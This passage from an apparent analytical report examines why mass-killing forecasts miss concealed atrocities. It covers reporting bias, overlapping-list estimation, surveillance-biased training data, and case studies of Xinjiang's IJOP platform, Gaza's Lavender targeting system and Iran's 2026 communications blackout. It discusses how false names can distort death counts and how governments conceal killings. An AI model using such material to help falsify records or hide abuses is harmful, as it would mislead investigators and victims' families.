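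Weidmann also proposed a test for wars with no military records. It assumes that news outlets will report a very deadly attack whether or not the area has phone coverage. If the apparent effect of phones on violence shrinks as attacks get deadlier, that effect is probably due to reporting bias. The effect did shrink in data from a study of phones and violence in Africa. Hollenbach and Pierskalla responded with their own versions of the test, which they say do not suggest reporting bias, so the African result is still in dispute.

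If the test's assumption is right, the way a government kills affects how much outsiders hear. Fifty massacres of 20 people each would probably make the news, while 1,000 people killed one or two at a time, in places without phones, might not. This uneven reporting also complicates comparisons like the one Gohdes made in Syria. Where people have no internet access, the murder of a single activist is easier to miss than the shelling of a market, so violence there could look more indiscriminate than it was. Such comparisons have to correct for unrecorded deaths.

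Even when attacks make the news, the reports often contain wrong details. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Weidmann described matching 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 with news-based records of the same events. Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the true one, and the errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. The casualty figures agreed in about half of the cases, and in the rest the news-based figures were not consistently too high or too low. These errors hardly matter for a yearly national forecast, but the location errors could easily lead an analyst checking a reported massacre against satellite images to search the wrong area.

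Both comparisons concern attacks that a foreign army had good reason to log. A government that kills its own civilians rarely gives researchers a log of the victims, so researchers need another way to estimate what the reports miss.

### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

Multiple systems estimation infers the number of unrecorded deaths from the overlap between lists of the dead. In the simplest version there are two lists. Suppose a human rights group has the names of 400 people killed in a province, a network of hospital staff has 300, and 120 names are on both. The human rights group therefore recorded 120 of the hospital network's 300 victims, or 40 percent. If it also recorded 40 percent of all victims, the total is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000. In general,

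estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both

Together the two lists contain 580 different people, so the estimate implies that 420 deaths are on neither.

The calculation depends on the lists being independent, meaning that a victim's presence on one does not change the chance of being on the other. In its simple form, it also requires that researchers match names correctly, that both lists cover the same set of deaths, and that at least one list gives every victim an equal chance of inclusion. Real lists often don't meet these conditions. Suppose soldiers killed another 500 people in a sealed-off valley that neither group gets news from. The lists do not change, so the estimate stays at 1,000 when the true figure is 1,500. In less extreme cases, victims who are hard for one group to find are also hard for the other to find, and the estimate is again too low. The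 estimate can also be too high if families who trust one group avoid the other, because the overlap is then unusually small.

With three or more lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between them. They still cannot estimate deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list, as is the case for deaths during a complete blackout.

False names, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If someone adds 100 invented victims to the hospital network's list, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333, because none of the invented names matches the other list. Misspellings can also inflate the estimate. If they cause researchers to miss 20 of the 120 genuine matches, it rises from 1,000 to 1,200. A government could add false names to a list and then expose them to discredit the whole count. Forgers don't need AI to do this, but AI would make plausible entries easier to write.

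### Pressure on the people who report

Exiles often collect names and testimony that nobody inside the country can safely gather, and governments pursue them abroad. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, describe a Chinese campaign against Uyghurs abroad, under way since 2016. Officials threaten to detain relatives in China to control what Uyghurs abroad say and do. A Yemeni activist who had moved to Belgium cut back her work after someone hacked her device and leaked her wedding photographs, which led to online attacks.

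AI makes the targets of both tactics easier to find, though neither tactic requires it. Facial recognition can match one photograph of a demonstration against a government database, and people who know this may stay away from protests even in a free country. Harrison and Wisniak acknowledge that they often can't tell whether AI was involved in a particular case, and some of their examples are hypothetical.

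Threats like these can undermine the overlap method as well as the raw count. If fear keeps the same families off every list, the method will miss their dead, as it misses the people in the sealed valley.

Intimidation could also affect what governments admit. Gibilisco and Steinberg's *Strategic Reporting* models why a government at war would disclose that it had killed noncombatants when doing so can lose it public support. In the model, governments decide what to disclose knowing that a nongovernmental organisation might investigate. A government that had scared off investigators might have less reason to admit killings, in which case both official and independent records would include fewer of them.

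### Abuse or information?

Better reporting can also mislead researchers. Many studies of repression rely on two yearly scales, which researchers code from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. The Political Terror Scale rates each country from 1 to 5 by how widely state violence threatens its people. The Cingranelli-Richards index (CIRI) scores political imprisonment, torture, political killings and disappearances from 0 to 2 each and adds the scores, so 8 is the best possible result. By these measures, the world's governments were about as abusive in 2010 as in the late 1970s, even though democracy had spread.

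In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, Clark and Sikkink suspected that better monitoring had hidden some real progress. Monitors had few sources in the 1970s. As they gained more, they found more abuse and began to cover more kinds of it, so a country could seem to get worse only because outsiders had learned more. Clark and Sikkink compared human rights scores for Latin American countries with figures from truth commissions, which had investigated the deaths and disappearances years later. In a 2010 draft, they reported that scores varied with the length of the annual report even after they allowed for the level of abuse, an effect they called mild to moderate. Brazil's scores for later years, when police abuse was widespread, were about as bad as those for the earlier period of large-scale killings and disappearances.

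They also found that scores tended to stay at the worst level. CIRI's thresholds help explain why. A country gets the worst score for political killings if there are 50 or more in a year, so a government that cut them from 5,000 to 100 would not improve its score. Coders often have to judge from a report's wording because it gives no numbers. The Early Warning Project uses neither scale as an input, but V-Dem's specialists may well read the same reports.

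Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, built the changing standard into a statistical model. In simplified form, the chance that a country scores at least k in year t is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βθ − cₖₜ)))

where θ is the country's true respect for human rights, β is how closely the score follows it, and cₖₜ is how demanding the monitors are that year. Suppose θ and β are both 1. If c rises from 0 to 1, the country's chance of a good score falls from 73 to 50 percent although its government has not changed.

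Earlier models kept c constant. Fariss let it vary over time for scores that come from annual reports, but held it constant for records of genocide, politicide and other extreme violence, because researchers update those records as evidence emerges. With this change, estimated average respect for human rights improves over time. Fariss also notes that state agents in Guatemala frequently made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty International did not document the practice until 1976, because its early work concentrated on political prisoners.

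The political scientists Cingranelli and Filippov doubt that the standard has changed and question whether mass killing belongs on the same scale as other abuses. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replies that they looked for the change in how academics turn reports into scores, but it happens earlier, when monitors write the reports.

For early warning, the weak point in Fariss's method is its fixed baseline, the record of mass killings. Fariss argues that the older models could be right only if the people who compile such records had applied looser and looser definitions of repression over time. Increasingly successful concealment would have much the same effect, because recorded killings would fall and the model would show progress. Fariss's estimates stop in 2010, before most AI surveillance, so this is a reason for caution about extending the method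 to later years and only a weak objection to the original result. Whether the abuses belong on one scale also matters more if governments substitute one form of repression for another, because a shift from massacre to mass detention could look like an improvement on a single scale.

### Experts who make the same mistake

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, raised a similar doubt about V-Dem, which supplies thirteen of the Early Warning Project's inputs. V-Dem's scores suggest that democracy has declined worldwide over the past decade. Little and Meng looked instead at facts that need little judgement, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, and found almost no decline. Incumbents were losing about as often as in the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. They suggest that constant news about threats to democracy may have made experts score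 more harshly. They accept that leaders may instead now be undermining democracy in ways that simple facts do not capture. Their own figures on the press would fit that explanation, because more journalists have gone to jail since the early 2000s while fewer have died for their work.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defend V-Dem's method in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions with defined answers rather than rating "democracy" as a whole. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are generally strict or lenient, and gives less weight to those whose answers differ from the other experts' answers. But Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all of a country's experts become stricter at the same time, the model probably cannot correct for it.

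In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025), V-Dem scholars Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues later tested directly for such a bias by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. If global pessimism drives experts' judgement, answering the global question first should have made them more pessimistic about their own country. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The same prompt did make experts more pessimistic about local restaurants, lowering that rating from 0.71 to 0.63.

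The experiment is fairly good evidence against a large bias. It doesn't rule out a modest one, since the margin of error includes a drop of 0.11 and only about a fifth of that year's experts took part. Marquardt and colleagues found that the scores these experts had already given V-Dem matched the experts' views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

Too much pessimism would produce false alarms, while concealment would make all of a country's experts too lenient if none of them had heard about the killings. V-Dem's model could not correct either error, and two of its safeguards might even make the second one worse. V-Dem reports a wider margin of error when experts disagree, so the margin would be narrow if they were all equally misinformed. If a single expert knew about the killings and recorded a deterioration that the others missed, the model might rate that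 expert as unreliable. Most V-Dem experts are citizens or residents of the countries they rate, which gives them knowledge that outsiders lack but exposes some of them to the pressure that exiles face.

### What silence is worth

How much an analyst should conclude from a lack of reports depends on the detection probability. Let p be the chance of a hidden mass killing before anyone checks for reports, and d the chance that outsiders would have heard of one by now. If nobody makes false reports, Bayes' rule gives

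P(killing | silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 5 percent and d is 90 percent, this is 0.005 / 0.955, or about 0.5 percent. If d is 30 percent, it is 0.035 / 0.985, or about 3.6 percent.

| Detection probability | Chance of a killing after silence, if it was 5% | If it was 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% |

In an open country, a lack of reports is strong evidence that nothing has happened, but under effective censorship it is almost no evidence at all. An analyst who assumes a 90 percent detection rate when the true rate is 30 percent will estimate the chance of a hidden killing at about one in 190 instead of one in 28.

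More sources help only if they can fail separately. If seven independent sources each have a 30 percent chance of hearing about a mass killing, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. If all seven depend on the same phone network and the government turns it off, they are little more useful than a single source.

False reports make reports weaker evidence of mass killing. If p is still 5 percent, d is still 30 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance of a convincing false report in a country with no mass killing, a report raises the probability of a killing to 61 percent, not 100. If the chance of a false report is 5 percent, a report raises it only to 24 percent. Fabricated reports can therefore protect a government that is killing people, even if pranksters or the government's opponents produced them.

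### What a model learns from missing onsets

Forecasters face a further problem because they train their models on the same incomplete record. Suppose the training data cover 4,000 country-years, 1,000 of them from states with heavy surveillance, and the true onset rate is 1 percent everywhere. There are then 10 onsets in the high-surveillance states and 30 elsewhere. Outsiders learn of all 30 but only 4 of the 10.

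| | Country-years | True onsets | Recorded onsets | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High surveillance | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Other states | 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 1.0% |

A logistic regression fitted to the recorded onsets would give surveillance a coefficient of about −0.92, which cuts the estimated odds of an onset by 60 percent. High-surveillance states would therefore appear safer, when they only conceal more of their onsets. If such a state had a true risk of 5 percent, the model would estimate it at about 2 percent.

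A backtest on the same records would not reveal the mistake, and the mistaken model would tend to score higher than one that had learned the true rates. Elastic-net regularization would not help either, because this pattern did not arise by chance. Collecting more data of the same kind would only reduce the apparent uncertainty in the model's estimates.

The Early Warning Project's model has no surveillance input, but errors linked to surveillance may still affect it. Governments that can afford extensive surveillance often have low infant mortality too, so the model's coefficient for infant mortality could reflect some of those errors.

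If forecasters knew the detection probability, they could correct the data by counting each recorded onset in a high-surveillance state as 1 / 0.4, or 2.5 onsets. But they would have to guess it, and the result depends heavily on the guess. If outsiders had learned of 8 of the 10 onsets, the coefficient would be only −0.23. The clustering of hidden onsets in high-surveillance states is also an assumption, because nobody has counted them. It is a reasonable assumption given the Early Warning Project's own list of places where governments keep observers out, which includes North Korea and Xinjiang.

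### Sources lost since 2025

Some recent losses of information result from funding cuts rather than repressive governments. In early 2025 the United States ended its funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which had carried out more than 450 household surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. In *Written evidence* to a UK parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) reported that the decision affected about 60 planned surveys, including surveys under way in 25 countries. For 86 countries, the programme had been the only available source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality.

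The programme survives in reduced form. Abdel Ghany reports that the Gates Foundation provided 39 million dollars, which lasts until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies another 4 million. The money keeps existing data available and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries. Training for local statisticians and most new data collection have stopped. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* describes a May 2026 meeting at which experts said that funding gaps remained. A United Nations task force reportedly plans to publish long-term proposals in March 2027.

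Losing household surveys probably does little immediate damage to mass killing forecasts. Forecasters use the surveys for estimates of infant mortality, and they can reuse old estimates for a few years. But a country without surveys also loses a way to discover killings that nobody reported at the time, because interviewers ask families who has died.

The State Department's annual human rights reports have also become less informative. The reports on 2024 were due by law on 25 February 2025 but came out on 12 August, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador* reports that officials had largely finished them under the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration then "adjusted" them to match its executive orders. Human Rights Watch's *US Rights Report Mixes Facts, Deception, Political Spin*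 (2025) objects that the new edition leaves out several standard categories of abuse. The entry on El Salvador no longer mentions poor prison conditions and says there were no credible reports of significant abuses, according to Michigan Public's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* (2025). The department has also closed most offices of its human rights bureau, including most of those that followed particular countries. Some observers expect this to lower the quality of the reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025).

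These cuts could reverse the effect that Clark and Sikkink described, because shorter reports may make governments look better when their behaviour has not improved. The Political Terror Scale scores the State Department and Amnesty International reports separately, so researchers can check for this by looking for countries where the gap between the two scores has widened since the 2024 edition. CIRI offers less protection against this bias because its rules make the State Department's report the main source. If the department no longer covers a category of abuse, the probability that its report will detect abuses of that kind is zero.

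Cuts to humanitarian aid create a similar gap in war zones and refugee camps. The Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from these places and warns that a lack of evidence becomes an excuse for inaction. A funding crisis at a major conflict data project such as UCDP would harm forecasting more directly, because recorded deaths could then fall in every country at once.

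## Leaked documents and insider accounts of surveillance and targeting systems

Governments' own files contain some of what news reports and household surveys miss. Leaked police records from Xinjiang, in north-west China, and interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza show in unusual detail how governments use software to choose whom to detain or attack. Neither case is the kind that the Early Warning Project forecasts, because Xinjiang has no documented mass killing and the Gaza war is cross-border.

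### How the Xinjiang platform flagged people

In 2014 the Chinese government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang after riots and attacks that it blamed on separatists and religious extremists. From 2017 officials interned large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in what the government calls vocational training centres. They used a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to help choose whom to intern.

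Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that police used to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. According to its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the platform tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles. It collected data from checkpoints, cameras (some with facial recognition) and "wifi sniffers" that log the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials typed in much of the other data after visiting people at home, including their blood type and the colour of their car. The platform linked all of this to each person's national identity number.

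The platform then flagged behaviour the authorities considered abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming too much electricity or staying abroad too long. The app also had officers record whether people used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Some people came under suspicion only because a relative had a new phone number. For each flag, the platform sent a task to a local officer, who questioned the person and reported whether the police should investigate further. When the platform recognised a wanted person at a checkpoint, it could recommend collecting information, holding the person for questioning or arresting them immediately.

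It is unclear how much of this was AI. Facial recognition is AI, but Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as one that prompts an investigation when the person driving a car is not its registered owner. The researchers never logged in to the central system, which they call "largely a black box", so it may have used more advanced methods. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists quotes an expert on Chinese documents who described the platform as replacing human judgement with AI. The app's code supports a more modest description of the platform as an automated alert system that draws on an enormous amount of data.

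### What officials decided

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture. The platform flagged people, and officials assessed them and sent them to camps, apparently without involving a prosecutor or a court. They detained one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. Officials cited terrorism or extremism in only about 10 percent of the detentions, and in about four-fifths of those cases the detainee was merely related to someone under suspicion.

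At first the officials' assessment seems to have filtered out few people. According to a police bulletin in the China Cables, a set of secret documents that ICIJ published in 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names in one week of June 2017. Security officials sent 15,683 of those people to camps and formally arrested another 706, together 67 percent of the names. The reasons ICIJ reports for the shortfall are mostly practical. Police could not find some people, and others were dead but someone else was using their identity cards.

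An official who helped run the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that superiors set quotas for arrests and that police began to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, the official said, officials worn out by the number of checks asked leading questions and recorded that all was well. This single anonymous account cannot show how common either practice was, but it suggests that in some places the number of detainees depended more on arrest quotas than on what the software found.

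The Diplomat's *What the China Cables Tell Us About Xinjiang* (2019) raises the question of whether China could have interned so many people without surveillance technology. Officials with quotas could probably have filled camps using paper files and informers, as earlier governments did, but they would have found it much harder to identify everyone who had used a foreign messaging app or received a call from abroad.

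Even with the software, the campaign required a large workforce. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people, and in 2017 Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, spoke of 100,000 police and paramilitary officers pursuing suspects. Xinjiang is therefore poor evidence for the argument that AI lets a government repress with fewer people. The app did help the leadership control its officials, because it scored them on how well they completed their tasks, which put an official who wanted to go easy on a neighbour at greater risk of exposure.

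### Scale, selection and forgery

The most complete figures come from one county, Konasheher. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes how an anonymous hacker broke into police computers there and in a second county, and passed on tens of thousands of files. The Konasheher spreadsheets list about 286,000 people, nearly the county's whole population in 2018. Between 12.3 and 12.7 percent of adults from its non-Han ethnic groups were in a camp, a detention centre or a prison. According to ICIJ, this was about 23,000 people, a rate more than 64 times China's national imprisonment rate.

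Konasheher is a mostly Uyghur county, so its rate may not apply to the rest of Xinjiang. Estimates of the number interned across the whole region reach a million or more. At the pace of that week in June 2017, officials would have needed a little over a year to intern a million people, so the total is feasible, though they may have interned unusually many that week.

Leaked files can mislead by omission even when every entry is true. The Aksu spreadsheet, titled "List of IJOP Trainees", leaves out anyone whom police picked up in another way. It can therefore show how the platform contributed to detention, but not what share of all detainees the platform had flagged. The Konasheher spreadsheets cover almost everyone in the county, so they do not have this problem there.

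The Chinese government called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". Its London embassy said trainees were free to go home regularly and that Xinjiang had had no terrorist incident in three years. Researchers have tested the leaks in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on the Aksu List as close relatives. Fourteen of 27 Chinese phone numbers on the list led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Researchers searched court records for 20 people whose crimes the list specified and found nothing, but those records are far from complete.

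Checks like these can establish that the people are real, but they are weaker evidence that officials detained each person for the stated reason, since a forger with a genuine register of residents could pass some of the checks. Zenz accepts that someone might plant false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much material, including thousands of photographs from police stations and camps. Since then, AI image generators have made volume weaker evidence that such files are authentic. Agreement with separately leaked documents is harder to fake, and the police files include a full copy of a document that had already appeared in part elsewhere.

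The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) judged some of the leaked Xinjiang documents "highly likely to be authentic", could not verify others, and used none of the documents as the only source for a finding. It also relied on official publications, satellite images and 40 interviews, 26 of them with people who said they had been detainees or staff in Xinjiang's facilities. The office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs "may constitute international crimes, in particular, crimes against humanity", according to JURIST's *Mass internment, forced labor and reproductive policing* (2022). It also found allegations of torture and sexual violence in the camps credible, according to ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps*.

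China had pressed the office not to publish the assessment, and a foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed it the next day. In its official statements, the government maintains that its policies in Xinjiang are a lawful response to terrorism and separatism.

### What outsiders could see, and when

The dates below come from Human Rights Watch, ICIJ, OHCHR and Zenz.

| Date | Sign | What outsiders could learn |
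|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Press conference by CETC, a state-owned military contractor | It was building a system to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour |
| Late 2017 | Reports of missing people, exile testimony, satellite images, procurement notices | A network of guarded camps existed |
| February 2018 | Human Rights Watch's first report on the platform | Police were using pooled data to flag people |
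| October 2018 | Statement by Xinjiang's governor | The government admitted that the centres existed |
| November 2019 | China Cables | Rules for running the camps, and one week's detentions |
| February 2020 | Karakax List, a leaked file on 311 detainees | Breaking birth limits was the main reason for detention |
| 2022 | Xinjiang Police Files | The share of one county's adults in detention |

Officials wanted "absolute secrecy" about the camps, according to a leaked directive quoted in The Diplomat. Mass internment was under way by June 2017, and outsiders were describing the camps by the end of that year. An operation of this size was evidently likely to be detected, even in a closed region with heavy censorship, because satellites could photograph the walls and watchtowers and local governments published tenders for the construction work.

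Researchers could count compounds with prison-like features in satellite images, but they could not tell how many people were inside or why. A tender might specify watchtowers and a police post but not who would be held there. The leaks supplied this missing information, but much too late for a warning. The June 2017 bulletin became public 29 months after the week it covers, and the Konasheher records came out about four years after the detentions they list.

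Birth suppression was harder to see than the camps because it involved no new walled compounds and fewer missing people. Official birth statistics appear only after the year ends, and births can also fall because people marry later or move away. The leaked lists helped interpret the statistics by showing that officials detained people for having too many children. The UN assessment may have understated this part of the campaign. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, a French diplomat reportedly said that someone had weakened a section on forced sterilisation hours before publication.

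The next government to try this may leave fewer traces. Zenz describes an October 2019 order under which Xinjiang officials moved local files to secure or offline systems and removed evidence of who was detained. Formal imprisonment has also partly replaced the camps, and many former inmates have received long sentences. Analysts looking for new camps could miss this change, because an existing prison may look no different from above. Procurement notices remained useful for a while, however. In January 2020, one revealed a contract worth about 43 million dollars for a platform of the same name in Ningxia, another region with a large Muslim minority.

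### A correct forecast that misses the atrocity

No public evidence shows that the authorities in Xinjiang deliberately killed enough people to meet the Early Warning Project's threshold of 1,000 in a year. People did die in custody. According to ICIJ, former detainee Mihrigul Tursun told a US commission that she had seen nine women die.

Foreseeable deaths from harsh conditions would count too. If a million people spent a year in the camps, one death per thousand detainees would reach the threshold of 1,000. But more than 1,000 of any million adults would normally die in a year, so investigators would need to know how many deaths the camps had caused. They can learn little about that from the leaked orders. A camp manual includes the instruction to "never allow abnormal deaths", while Chen told police to shoot anyone who tried to run.

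Suppose that in 2017 a model ranked China 40th in the world for risk. Because no onset was recorded, that low rank would count as correct, while a rank of 20th would have counted as a false alarm. The model would score better for not warning of what may be the largest internment of an ethnic and religious minority since the Second World War. More accurate data would not fix this, because the model does not forecast mass detention or birth suppression.

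The UN genocide convention also covers measures intended to prevent births within a group. The United States, Canada, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, France and Lithuania have called China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide, according to The Strategist. Whether China had the intent that genocide requires remains in dispute. A mass killing dataset can correctly have no new entry for a government that six countries accuse of genocide.

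A forecast of killing could still have helped if the repression had raised China's estimated risk enough to draw attention to the country. The Early Warning Project's inputs make a large increase unlikely. None measures detention or births. One is the share of the population that faces discrimination, but China's 11 million Uyghurs are less than 1 percent of its people and faced discrimination well before 2017. The input on whether civil liberties vary by region could have raised the estimate more, since Xinjiang was so much worse than the rest of the country. But it would have changed little if specialists had already judged that China's regions differed because of Tibet and the earlier treatment of Xinjiang.

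The warning would also have come late. The project used data for 2017 in its 2018–19 forecast, which it published in 2018, when the camps were already full.

### Target selection in Gaza

In Gaza the main uncertainty is whether the dead were lawful targets. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, draws on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program, Lavender, that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It used machine learning to find features that known members had in common, such as patterns of communication, and looked for the same features in everyone else.

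At its peak the system marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on where officers set the threshold, and one officer said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. The lower threshold added more police and civil defence workers to the list, some of whom had also been labelled as Hamas operatives in the training data.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army approved general use of Lavender's lists. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The number could well be higher, because the error rate at one threshold may not hold at a lower one. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining check was that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds.

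Human decisions affected the number of civilian deaths more than the software did. According to the officers, commanders chose to bomb suspects in their homes, usually at night, and two officers said the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The software chose names and signalled when a suspect had come home. Under those rules, many relatives and neighbours would have died even if the list of names had contained no errors.

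The Israeli military denies much of this account. It says its systems only assist analysts, who must independently confirm that each target is lawful. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" in a reply to the Guardian, quoted in *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) on the law blog Opinio Juris. The post notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The main dispute is therefore over how carefully people checked the results.

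Later work has not settled that dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but added that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems. The six officers can describe what they did and what their superiors told them, but not how often other units did the same. Officers who agree to speak to a critical magazine may also be more troubled than most, although one of the six defended the practice.

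The use of such systems is spreading. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces used an AI system to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Forecasts of killing within one country do not cover that campaign or Gaza. A government could use the same methods against its own population, and the forecasts would then apply.

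### How targeting systems could change the warning signs

Analysts look for recruitment and hate propaganda partly because many past perpetrators needed ordinary people to identify victims and help kill them. Just Security notes that the UN's atrocity framework lists the capacity to recruit large numbers of supporters as an indicator. In a book on AI and war, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit called human staff a "bottleneck" in finding targets. A government that removed this bottleneck, and had aircraft to carry out the attacks, might need neither informers nor militias, and would then have less reason to broadcast hatred of the victims in advance.

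Neither case shows recruitment and incitement becoming less common, since Xinjiang involved hundreds of thousands of officials and Israel was openly at war. But if they do become less common before mass killing, analysts will have to rely more on preparations specific to these systems. Just Security suggests watching for companies that give user data to the authorities, and for communication networks that a government keeps open to monitor them. Rules on how many bystanders an army may kill would be even more informative, but outsiders rarely see them before the killing starts.

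Targeting systems make it easier for a government to present killings as lawful. If it has a file and a score for each person it kills, it can describe them all as militants and everyone who died beside them as unavoidable losses. Its internal records may support that description even when it is false. Human Rights Watch warns in its 2026 briefing that users may not see errors in an AI system's inferences, and that later reports may not show them. A leaked list of strikes could therefore be authentic and still record a civil defence worker as a fighter.

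Such doubts could keep a mass killing out of the record. Suppose a government fighting an insurgency at home bombs the houses of 400 suspects in a year, killing each suspect and three bystanders, for a total of 1,600 deaths. If Early Warning Project staff accept that the government was aiming only at insurgents, they will not record a mass killing, because the 1,200 bystanders were not deliberate targets. To record one, they would need evidence that most of the suspects were civilians or that the army meant to kill their families. That evidence would be in the targeting system's thresholds and error checks, which the government controls.

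Researchers could count the deaths as battle deaths, which might still raise the country's estimated risk. The project would then score its warning as a false alarm.

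## Case studies of mass killing under communications blackouts

The camps in Xinjiang stood for years, long enough for researchers to photograph them and for a hacker to copy police files, but a massacre can be over in days. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters, most of them apparently within two days, during a nationwide communications shutdown. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, killed thousands of people as they took the besieged city of El Fasher. Outsiders learned of both massacres within days but still do not know how many people died in either.

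### Eleven days of escalation in Iran

The protests began in Tehran's bazaar on 28 December 2025 over poor economic conditions. By 8 January they had reached all 31 provinces and around 190 cities, according to *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* (2026) by Iran Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Norway.

At first the government was conciliatory, and on 29 December President Masoud Pezeshkian called for talks with the protesters' representatives. But the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) reports that security forces were shooting protesters dead by about 31 December. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that protest was justified but that "rioters" should be put in their place, and the Revolutionary Guards in one province declared that the period of appeasement was over.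 By then at least 28 protesters and bystanders had died in eight provinces, according to one human rights group. On 4 January officers reportedly raided a hospital in Ilam and beat injured protesters and staff.

Anyone following the news could see these signs, which resemble the accelerators Gurr and Harff described. Iran was also in the top 30 of the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 list, but a date could not be predicted from a two-year risk estimate, and the visible signs gave little indication of the scale of the killing. Past crackdowns were also a poor guide. The UN mission had found crimes against humanity in the suppression of the 2022–23 protests, yet its chair, Sara Hossain, described the government's response this time as "a clear and extreme escalation".

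### What the shutdown hid

At 22:00 on 8 January the Iranian government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. Killing increased sharply soon after, as millions of people took to the streets. A witness from Kerman told Iran Human Rights that state forces fired machine guns at protesters there that day and that one hospital received at least 80 bodies. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

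Iran's January 2026 shutdown gave almost no advance warning of the mass killing of protesters, and it would also have been an unreliable signal. Iran had cut the internet during the Israeli air campaign of June 2025, and did so again when American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026. An alarm triggered by national shutdowns would have sounded three times in about nine months, but only once during a mass killing of protesters.

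Iranians were the first people the blackout left uninformed. According to the UN Human Rights Council paper, they did not know how much violence was taking place elsewhere in the country. Some who went out on 9 January may not have known that soldiers in other cities had used machine guns the night before.

Outsiders learned the basic facts quickly. Within days, Human Rights Watch was checking videos from morgues and hospitals, and Iranian groups and news media were reporting thousands of deaths. By 11 January, footage was circulating of families searching among what appeared to be hundreds of body bags at Kahrizak, a forensic centre south of Tehran. Other accounts came from people who had just left Iran, brief phone calls, and users of Starlink, a satellite internet service.

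State media supplied some of the evidence. They showed trucks carrying bodies and interviewed a forensic doctor, who said more than 900 bodies had been taken to Kahrizak between 8 and 11 January. Officials presumably allowed the coverage because they were blaming the deaths on terrorists. On 17 January Khamenei acknowledged that thousands of people had died.

The shutdown hid the existence of a massacre for a few days at most, but it obscured the details for much longer. The internet was still largely off on 24 January. Hossain's mission considers 8 and 9 January the deadliest days, while Iran Human Rights reported mass killings until 11 January. No daily count is reliable enough to show how the deaths were distributed over those days.

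### The competing death tolls

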